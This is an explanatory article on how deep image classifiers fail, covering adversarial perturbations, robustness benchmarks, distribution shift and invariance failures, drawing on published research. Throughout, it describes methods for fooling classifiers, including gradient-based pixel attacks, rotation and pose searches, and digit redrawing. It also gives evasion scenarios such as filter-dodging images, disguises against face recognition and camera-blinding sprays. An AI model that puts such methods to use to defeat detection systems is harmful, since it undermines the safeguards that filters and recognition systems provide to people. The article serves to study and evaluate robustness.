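# How deep networks fail: failure modes beyond minimal adversarial perturbations

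## What is a minimal adversarial perturbation, and what counts as a failure?

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such networks label photographs, read medical scans, detect pedestrians for cars and write text. Many of their mistakes follow recurring patterns. In one pattern that researchers have studied especially closely, a change to the input too small for a person to notice alters the network's answer. But networks also fail without an attacker, for example in fog, on patients from a new hospital, or when they rely on cues that happened to work in the training data but no longer do.

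In the simplest setting, a classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A deep network passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, governed by adjustable values called weights. Training runs labelled examples through the network and nudges the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability.

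A network can reach a low loss on its training examples just by memorising them, so developers hold some data back. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual split into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set that nobody uses until training is over. The test error is the share of test inputs that the network gets wrong. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) explains that this estimates the risk, the probability of a mistake on a new input from the same source.

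Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution, the "closed-world assumption". We can expect a test error of 1% to carry over to run-time data only if this assumption holds. Castro and colleagues warn that in medicine it often fails once a model leaves the lab.

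### The 2013 discovery

Adversarial examples were surprising because they appeared inside the closed world, close to images that networks classified correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. They couldn't search for it exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and tuned the weighting until the network gave that label.

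The search succeeded for every network and every image tested. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image.

Random noise does much less damage than crafted changes. On the MNIST handwritten digits, crafted changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Images crafted against one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the images crafted against the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size.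 When both the crafted changes and the noise were enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. The weakness is therefore not just an accident of one training run, although the transfer at the original size was modest. They tentatively suggested that such inputs are too improbable to appear in a test set except very rarely, but are scattered densely enough that nearly every test image has one close by.

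### How to measure a small change

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. For a two-pixel change of (0.03, −0.04), the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, which lets every pixel value move by up to eight brightness steps. Neither norm matches human perception very well. For example, sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel is invisible but can produce a large norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) named better measures of perceptual similarity as a direction for research in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

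With a norm in hand, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the perturbation of an image x as the solution of

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x. The formula contains only the classifier's label. A *minimal adversarial perturbation* also requires that the true label stay the same: if the smallest change that turns a "3" into an "8" really does draw an 8, the network has made no error.

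The other common formulation fixes the size beforehand. Mądry and colleagues choose a budget ε and look for the change that does the most damage within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, θ stands for the weights and y is the true label. Their search method, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Training the network on the images it finds is adversarial training, the standard defence.

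The two formulations are closely related. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that the results of a minimum-norm attack can be used to compute accuracy at any perturbation budget. Suppose a network misclassifies one of five test images, and the smallest perturbations that change its prediction on the other four have sizes 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 0.03, only the last two images stay correctly classified, so accuracy is 40%. This 40% is the network's *small-perturbation robustness* at that budget, meaning the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every change up to a fixed size.

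In practice the measured figure is usually an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-attacked several published defences. The accuracy of one fell from 75% to below 10%, and that of another fell from 75% to zero.

Stronger standard attacks have since made the scores more trustworthy, and the scores have risen. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, and the most robust of its CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255 scores 75.28%. That model still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack, and its robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 93.6% against 99.5% for the best ordinary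 model.

### A worked example with a line

Finding the minimal perturbation for a deep network requires a search, but for a linear classifier its size can be calculated directly. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and it chooses a label based on the sign of the score. The boundary between the labels is the set of points where the score is zero, so the L2 size of the minimal perturbation is the distance from x to that boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

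Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1). The score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and the L2 norm of w is 5, so the L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is 1. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8), which points in the opposite direction to w. It moves x to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is zero, and going slightly further flips the label. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 5/7 ≈ 0.71, and the smallest change lowers both inputs by that amount.

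With two inputs these are large changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that much smaller changes are enough when there are many inputs. If n inputs each move by ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With weights of size 0.01, changing each input by one brightness step (1/255) shifts the score by about 5.9, enough to overturn a score of 5. If each input instead moves up or down at random, most of the movements cancel and the typical shift is about 0.015. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of n, here about 388. Fawzi and colleagues report the same square-root relation between random and worst-case robustness for both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

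Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At an L-infinity budget of 0.25, which allows visible changes, the error rose to 99%. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. This is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more nonlinearity along the attack direction than along random ones. Many small changes do add up to a large one in linear models, but this is probably too simple as a full account of deep networks.

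### Four different numbers

Much confusion about robustness comes from treating these quantities as one:

- **Average error**: the expected loss on inputs from the original distribution D. Ordinary test error estimates it.
- **Error under the worst small change**: for each input from D, take the highest loss within the budget ε, then average over inputs.
- **Error on a shifted distribution**: the expected loss on inputs from some other distribution D′, such as next year's patients.
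- **Worst case**: the highest loss on any plausible input at all.

A toy example from Fawzi and colleagues separates the first two. One class of images has vertical stripes and the other has horizontal stripes, and every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the first class than in the second. A linear classifier that uses only the brightness offset makes no errors, but an invisible change in brightness is enough to fool it. A classifier that uses the direction of the stripes also makes no errors, and fooling it requires redrawing the stripes. If a new camera produced the same stripes without the offset, the brightness classifier could only guess, even without an attack.

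Average error cannot exceed error under the worst small change, since the budget includes making no change. Uesato and colleagues show that error under the worst small change is a lower bound on the worst case, provided that the altered images are themselves valid inputs. Error on a shifted distribution has no fixed place in this order and may even be lower than average error, if the new population is easier. The worst case matters where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable, but computing it would mean searching every possible input. If the loss only counts right and wrong, the worst case also distinguishes poorly between networks, because it equals 1 for any network that mislabels a single plausible input.

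Another measure is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct when the perturbation is random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it to compare training methods in *PRBench*. They consider it closer to practice because many applications can tolerate some bad inputs as long as the risk stays below a threshold.

### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Its four main forms need different remedies.

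In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognize dogs from photographs and is then given drawings of them. The correct label is still "dog", but the network fails because training fitted it only to the region of input space where the photographs lay.

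In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of the start of flu season, when pneumonia cases surge but pneumonia looks the same as before. Suppose a sign on a scan appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the sign has about a 7% chance of having the disease. If 10% do, the chance is 47%. A model that learned the first figure will badly underestimate the risk during flu season. Real differences can be larger. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from the original hospital were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second hospital and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. The patients also differed in age, so label shift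 was not the only shift.

*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and label. If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, some readings once labelled "normal" become "high", and a model trained on the old labels gets them wrong even though the patients haven't changed. In practice, several things can change at once. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes models trained on diagnosis codes that got worse from 2020 onwards, when the pandemic brought new codes and changed how often codes appeared and how they related to each other.

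*Subpopulation shift* is a change in the mix of groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) models the groups as domains whose shares of the data vary. A land-use classifier in the collection was right on 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. The same classifier's accuracy would be about 53% on a test set with nine American images for every African one, and 44% on an even mix. For this reason, Koh and colleagues typically judge models by accuracy on the worst group, which does not depend on the mix.

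The names are not fully settled. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of a new class as label shift, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* counts it as a shift in the inputs.

### Errors, failure modes and harm

An *error* is a single wrong output. A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a model gives a wrong or harmful output, and a useful description names its trigger and its effect, such as "misses pedestrians in dark clothing at night". Two networks can both have a test error of 1% even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other makes all of its mistakes on such pedestrians. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that error on held-out data may not make failure modes obvious. They also doubt that the standard small-perturbation setting matches any specific security concern.

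*Harm* is what happens to people, property or the environment, and it depends on the system around the model. If a pedestrian detector misses someone in a shop's visitor counter, the daily total is off by one. If the same detector misses someone in a car's emergency braking system, that person may die. Even in the car, a miss in one video frame may not matter if the detector finds the person in the next, whereas a miss that lasts two seconds can be fatal. Safety engineers therefore start from the hazards of the whole system, as Hodge and colleagues describe. They ask how each component could contribute to those hazards and derive its requirements from the answer. Any scheme for sorting errors by severity also needs information about how the model is used.

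Responding to a failure can also cause harm. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that operators had to switch off a widely used sepsis alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changed patient population. This stopped the correct alerts as well as the false ones.

Small perturbations are one trigger among several, as the everyday examples below illustrate.

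| Failure mode | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Small-perturbation failure | A banned photo with imperceptible pixel changes gets past an upload filter |
| Invariance failure | A review gains the word "not", and the classifier still rates it positive |
| Failure on corrupted input | A parking camera with rain on the lens misses a bollard |
| Failure on a new data source | A model trained on one hospital's X-rays misreads those from another hospital's scanner |
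| Shortcut failure | A cow detector that relies on grass misses a cow on a beach |
| Overconfidence | A mushroom app labels a poisonous species edible, with 99% confidence |
| Language-model and agent failures | An assistant invents a train time, or deletes the wrong folder |

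## How much does resistance to small perturbations tell us about safety?

Robustness to small perturbations is convenient to measure. Two laboratories that use the same dataset, size limit and attack can compare their networks with a single number. A high number is not enough to show that a network is safe to use, because attacks and accidental changes to the input seldom stay within the size limit, and a network can score well inside the limit and badly outside it.

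### How current models score

The RobustBench leaderboard tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel collected the results for 186 models on CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The table shows the most robust model at each perturbation budget, alongside the best ordinary model.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
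|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These were the leading scores in July 2026, although the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The CIFAR-100 model still misclassifies more than half of its test images under attack. The gap between the last two columns is partly due to the stronger designs of the best ordinary models, but robust models also score 4 to 14 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same design, depending on the dataset and budget.

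A perfect robustness score may not be the right target. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Bartoldson and colleagues in which robustness on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as models and data grow, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. If a change alters what people see, a model that keeps its old answer can be making a mistake, called an invariance failure.

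### What real attackers can do

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations and asked which real attackers would obey the rules in them. In nearly all the papers, the attacker receives a random image from the data, may change it only within a norm bound, and wins if the network mislabels it. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem.

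Real attackers work under other constraints, which Gilmer and colleagues sorted into five levels of freedom.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| **Indistinguishable perturbation**: a given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| **Content-preserving perturbation**: a given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
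| **Non-suspicious input**: any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| **Content-constrained input**: any input that carries a required payload | A spam image that must show its advertisement, or malware that must still run |
| **Unconstrained input**: anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

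Research on small perturbations usually assumes an attacker who must make a barely visible change to a given image. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable. Subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different image. People watching a pirated match will tolerate an odd crop. Someone sneaking a banned photo past an upload filter needs viewers only to recognise the photo, so a thick border might be enough. A case that requires undetectable changes could still turn up, but the burden of proof seems to lie with those who justify the size limit on security grounds.

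The most common example in this literature is a stop sign altered very slightly so that self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car needs some way to stay safe when a sign is missing, whatever its classifier's robustness score. Gilmer and colleagues also argue that a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras would do better with a spray that overexposes the photograph than with a plate designed to fool software, because the spray also stops a human reviewer from reading the plate.

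The norm budget also excludes some invisible changes, such as the one-pixel sideways shift mentioned earlier. Where black meets white, that shift changes some pixels by almost the full brightness range, so its L-infinity norm is close to 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. A budget large enough to cover such shifts would also allow changes that are obvious or that destroy the content.

### The test set attack

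In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the network gets one wrong. This works on any network with a test error above zero, and it works better if a defence has raised that error. The robust CIFAR-10 model in the first row of the table of scores gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, so an attacker drawing images at random needs about 16 tries on average. The same attacker needs an average of 200 tries against the best ordinary model, which has an error of 0.5%.

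People already fool image classifiers for fun. "Not Hotdog" is a phone app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling it with objects including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These users presumably knew nothing about the app's network.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argued instead in a section under his name that the number of errors, or the share of the input space they fill, is usually the wrong measure for security. It matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against many models. A simple one-step attack computes one altered version of each image. Together these altered images occupy zero volume in the input space, but nearly all of them fool an undefended network. An attacker can rely on this method, whereas the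 test set attack depends on luck and does not let the attacker choose which image the network misclassifies.

Goodfellow therefore wanted developers to estimate how often attackers will be present and to weigh the two kinds of error accordingly. The robust CIFAR-10 model makes 5.9 more mistakes than the ordinary model per 100 unattacked images but, if attacks within the budget always beat the ordinary model, about 75 fewer per 100 attacked images. The two models then make the same number of mistakes when about 7.3% of all images are attacked, and above that share the robust model is the better choice.

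Goodfellow's objection seems right, and it weakens the test set attack as an argument against these defences. But it does not justify the size limit. The 7.3% figure holds only if attackers stay within that limit, and a bag over a stop sign is also easy to find, repeat and use against many models.

### The case for a toy problem

A better defence of the small budget is that it makes networks easier to test, which has little to do with security. Testing a network on a new input requires the right answer, which a person must usually supply. If the budget is small enough, the altered image keeps the label of the original, so a computer can check millions of altered images without help. Gilmer and colleagues explain that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose the setting in 2014 as a toy problem for this reason, hoping that a solution would generalise to harder problems.

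By 2018 this hope had largely failed. The best defences trained networks directly on the quantity being measured, and the gains did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Many scores were also inflated because the defences had been tested against weak attacks, and researchers had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than first reported. Finding the worst change within the budget is in general NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Goodfellow still considered the work useful as basic research into how networks behave, and thought it might benefit security later.

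### Small perturbations and ordinary error

Resistance to small perturbations would be better evidence of safety if it were closely connected to the mistakes that networks make without an attacker. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) looks for such a connection in an artificial dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network must tell which sphere a point lies on, and measuring the point's distance from the centre is enough to do this perfectly.

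They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on another 20 million. They then searched for errors from random starting points on the inner sphere, staying on its surface so that every point they tried was a valid input with a known label. On average, they found an error at a distance of 0.18, while the closest two among 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart. Errors were too rare to find by ordinary testing, yet a typical point had one nearby.

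This happens because of how spheres behave in many dimensions. Nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. Suppose that the errors fill 1% of the surface and that they all huddle around one pole, as far as possible from everything else. In 500 dimensions, even this cap reaches almost to the equator, where most of the other points are. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved that this limits every classifier, whatever its design. If μ is the error rate and n the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

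Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a value from a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% this is 2.33, and dividing by the square root of 500 gives a distance of about 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000. The networks they trained came close to the limit, so on this dataset the only way to move errors much further away is to make far fewer of them.

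Test error limits robustness less tightly for real images. For the MNIST digits, the same researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59. For a real network with 0.7% error, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry would therefore allow a digit classifier to become several times more robust without any improvement in its test error.

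Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a closer link by looking at errors on noisy images instead of clean ones. They used Gaussian noise, which adds to every pixel value an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier the link is exact. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the decision boundary can carry an image across it. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. So if the boundary lies at distance d, the error rate under noise is

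μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below t.

At an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the nearest error is about 2.33σ. Because the noise adds up over all the pixels, its typical length is much greater, at σ√n, or about 388σ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is. With σ = 0.1, the distances are 0.23 and 38.8. A classifier that gets 99% of heavily noisy versions of an image right must still have an adversarial example close to the clean one, even if its boundary has no strange kinks.

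Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results lay near the linear prediction, but the fit is loose for individual images. For one panda photograph, the formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

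This makes accuracy in noise an easy check on a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the check can miss a real improvement. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST resisted small perturbations better but was no more accurate in noise.

### Tests without a size limit

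If attackers and accidents aren't limited to small perturbations, it makes sense to test changes that are large in any norm but don't change the right answer. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image, and counted the image as correct only if the network got every version right. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

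An attacker can do this without access to the weights, since a few random tries are usually enough. Attacks that follow the gradient of the loss work well on pixels, but here they often got stuck and missed errors that the plain search found. A developer who used only these standard tools would overestimate the network's robustness to rotation. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data solved most of the problem on MNIST but helped only slightly on the other datasets. On ImageNet, it gave 34% accuracy under the strongest attack. With further measures, such as training on the worst of ten random versions of each image, the best model reached 56%.

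Turning an object in 3D lowers accuracy even more than turning the picture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, recognised 83% of the renders in common poses, so the artificial images were not the main problem. With random positions and rotations, its accuracy on the median object was only 3%. A turn of about 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4% also fooled ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and 75.5% fooled an object detector trained on different data.

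Many of the random poses behind the 3% figure show a distant object or one at an angle that drivers never see, so the figure does not measure accuracy on a road. But buses do overturn, and Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of objects in strange poses that the network also got wrong. Training on the misclassified poses did not help much with new objects of the same class.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that would not limit attackers to particular kinds of change, such as rotations or new poses. Defenders would submit a network that labels pictures "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would see the network's code and weights and could submit any picture. They would win if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the network confidently gave the other label. A single such mistake would break the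 defence, and the first network to survive for 90 days would take the main prize. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, a network would have to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly.

Because the proposal drops the norm budget, an attack image can no longer inherit its label from an original image, so people must judge every attack. Brown and colleagues also explained why a fixed list of attacks would not be enough. They wrote a few lines of code as a "defence" that added random noise and hid the network's confidence scores. It stopped both pixel attacks planned for the warm-up round without making the network any more reliable.

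### Whether the gains carry over

A network trained to resist small perturbations may not cope better with other changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that resistance to pixel changes was "largely orthogonal" to resistance to rotations and shifts, meaning that having one did not imply having the other. An attacker who combined pixel changes with rotation did more damage than one who used either alone.

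Gilmer and colleagues tried a harsher test on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the strongest defence on that dataset. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, accuracy fell to 0% even though the digit remained clearly legible. They also drew a line at a random angle across each image, which requires no knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

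Ford and colleagues had more encouraging results on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on foggy and low-contrast ones. At the most severe contrast reduction, accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. A network that resists small perturbations can therefore perform better, the same or worse under other changes, depending on the change. These comparisons all date from 2017 to 2019, and larger modern networks may behave somewhat differently.

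More recently, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models on six kinds of visible alteration, including coloured geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic renderings, with no limit on the size of the change. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the change. The rate averaged close to 50% for an older ResNet-50 and 10.3% for DINOv2-G, a much larger model trained without labels on 142 million selected images. Across the 36 models, having ten times as many weights was associated with a rate about 12.5 points lower. Having ten times as much training data was associated with a difference of only half a point after controlling for model size. Zimmerli and colleagues ran no small-perturbation attacks, so their results cannot show whether a good leaderboard score predicts resistance to visible changes. The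 results do suggest that a model can become much more resistant to visible changes without adversarial training.

Training ResNet-50 on images with masks helped it handle masks with new shapes and angles, but not masks in new colours. On an easier task with ten classes, six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every mask strength. At the highest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right.

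Protection against one kind of change carries over unevenly to others, so a developer cannot infer a network's resistance to one kind from its score on another. Gilmer and colleagues recommended reserving whole families of changes for testing. This gives some indication of how a network will respond to changes its developers did not foresee, though a determined attacker may still find a change that belongs to none of the tested families.

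## How can a network fail by not noticing a change that matters?

The attacks described so far alter an image without changing the correct answer, and they succeed when the network's answer changes. A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct one changes, for example by still answering "3" after someone turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both failures using an oracle O, which gives the label people would give. Let f be the classifier, x an image it labels correctly, and x* an altered version of x with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget for the change.

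- In a small-perturbation failure, f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that O(x*) = O(x).
- In an invariance failure, f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x).

The altered image must still show something that people can label, so a confident answer to a meaningless image doesn't count.

The idea comes from an earlier experiment that set no limit on the size of the change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards. Its last layer holds 1,000 class scores and many leftover values that play no part in the classification. They combined the scores of one photograph with the leftover values of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked much like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. They attributed much of the problem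 to cross-entropy, the standard loss, which does not reward a network for using every feature that bears on the label.

Tramèr and colleagues limited the size of the change because, without a limit, it is trivial to change the digit while keeping the network's final label the same. An attacker could replace an 8 with any unrelated image of another digit that the network mistakes for an 8.

### Stable and wrong

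No small perturbation can change the output of a classifier that answers "3" to every image. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this constant classifier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* to show that stability alone does not make a classifier useful. Whenever a 3 is redrawn as another digit, the classifier still answers "3", which is an invariance failure. An ordinary accuracy test exposes the problem because the classifier gets about 90% of digits wrong.

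Testing can miss the same fault. Jacobsen and colleagues used the concentric spheres from the previous section, with radii 1 and 1.3, and wrote a classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It computes a point's length from the other 490 and labels the point "inner" if the result is below a threshold. Ten coordinates typically account for only 2% of the squared length, so the classifier still scores nearly 100% on test data.

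Suppose the threshold is 1.13. A typical point on the outer sphere has a length of 1.29 in the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and 0.18 in the ten that it ignores. The perturbation attack shrinks the first length to just under 1.13 and increases the second to about 0.64. The point's total length is still 1.3, so it remains on the outer sphere, but the classifier now classifies it as "inner".

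The invariance attack starts from a point on the inner sphere, whose two parts have typical lengths of 0.99 and 0.14. It leaves the first part unchanged and stretches the second to 0.84. This moves the point to the outer sphere without changing anything the classifier uses, so the output stays "inner".

Each attack works only from its own starting sphere. No point on the inner sphere can have a partial length above 1, so a tester who ran only perturbation attacks on inner points would find nothing wrong. Yet both attacks reveal the same flaw, because both end at points on the outer sphere with an unusually large ignored part.

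### Redrawing digits

To look for such failures in real networks, Jacobsen and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. They did this without consulting any network:

1. They took a test image, such as an 8, and collected training images of other digits.
2. They slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized those images, and chose the version that differed from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
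3. They marked the pixels that differed by more than half the brightness range and grouped them into clusters.
4. They applied different combinations of clusters to the 8 and used a generative network to pick the most convincing digit.

The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. A second method let every pixel change, but by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blended the image towards a chosen digit. This limit is common for MNIST but almost ten times the usual one for colour photographs.

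Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

The published success rates conflict. In their introduction, Jacobsen and colleagues report that the label changed for 55% of the images with few altered pixels and 21% of the images with the 0.3 budget. In their results, they count 48 and 14 out of 100, requiring at least 70% of the judges to agree on the new label. The 2020 paper, by the same five researchers, repeats 55% and 21% and applies the 70% rule to the first figure. But it also counts 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, and adding 55 to these gives 107 images out of 100, while adding 48 gives exactly 100. The higher figures may come from a looser rule, in which the judges' most common answer sets the label, since both papers use that rule to select images for testing networks. For 70%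 agreement, 48 and 14 are the safer figures.

People can change an image's label more reliably than the algorithm can. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images, while one of the researchers, editing pixels by hand, succeeded on 88% of a set of 50.

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several networks on the images whose label had changed. The table shows how often three of the networks gave the new human label.

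| Network | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network does best in every column, but the comparison is weak. The middle column uses only about 21 images. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel images and on none of the 0.3 images, which is no better than the network in the second row. A second experiment gives better evidence because its networks differed only in training budget. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the relabelled digits.

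### Why a fixed radius can make this worse

Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.25. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 then teaches the network to label that 5 a 3. A budget of 0.2 avoids this, but leaves the network vulnerable to larger changes that don't affect how people read the digit. No single budget solves both problems, because norms match human judgement poorly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph. Random noise with the same L2 norm as that change was barely visible.

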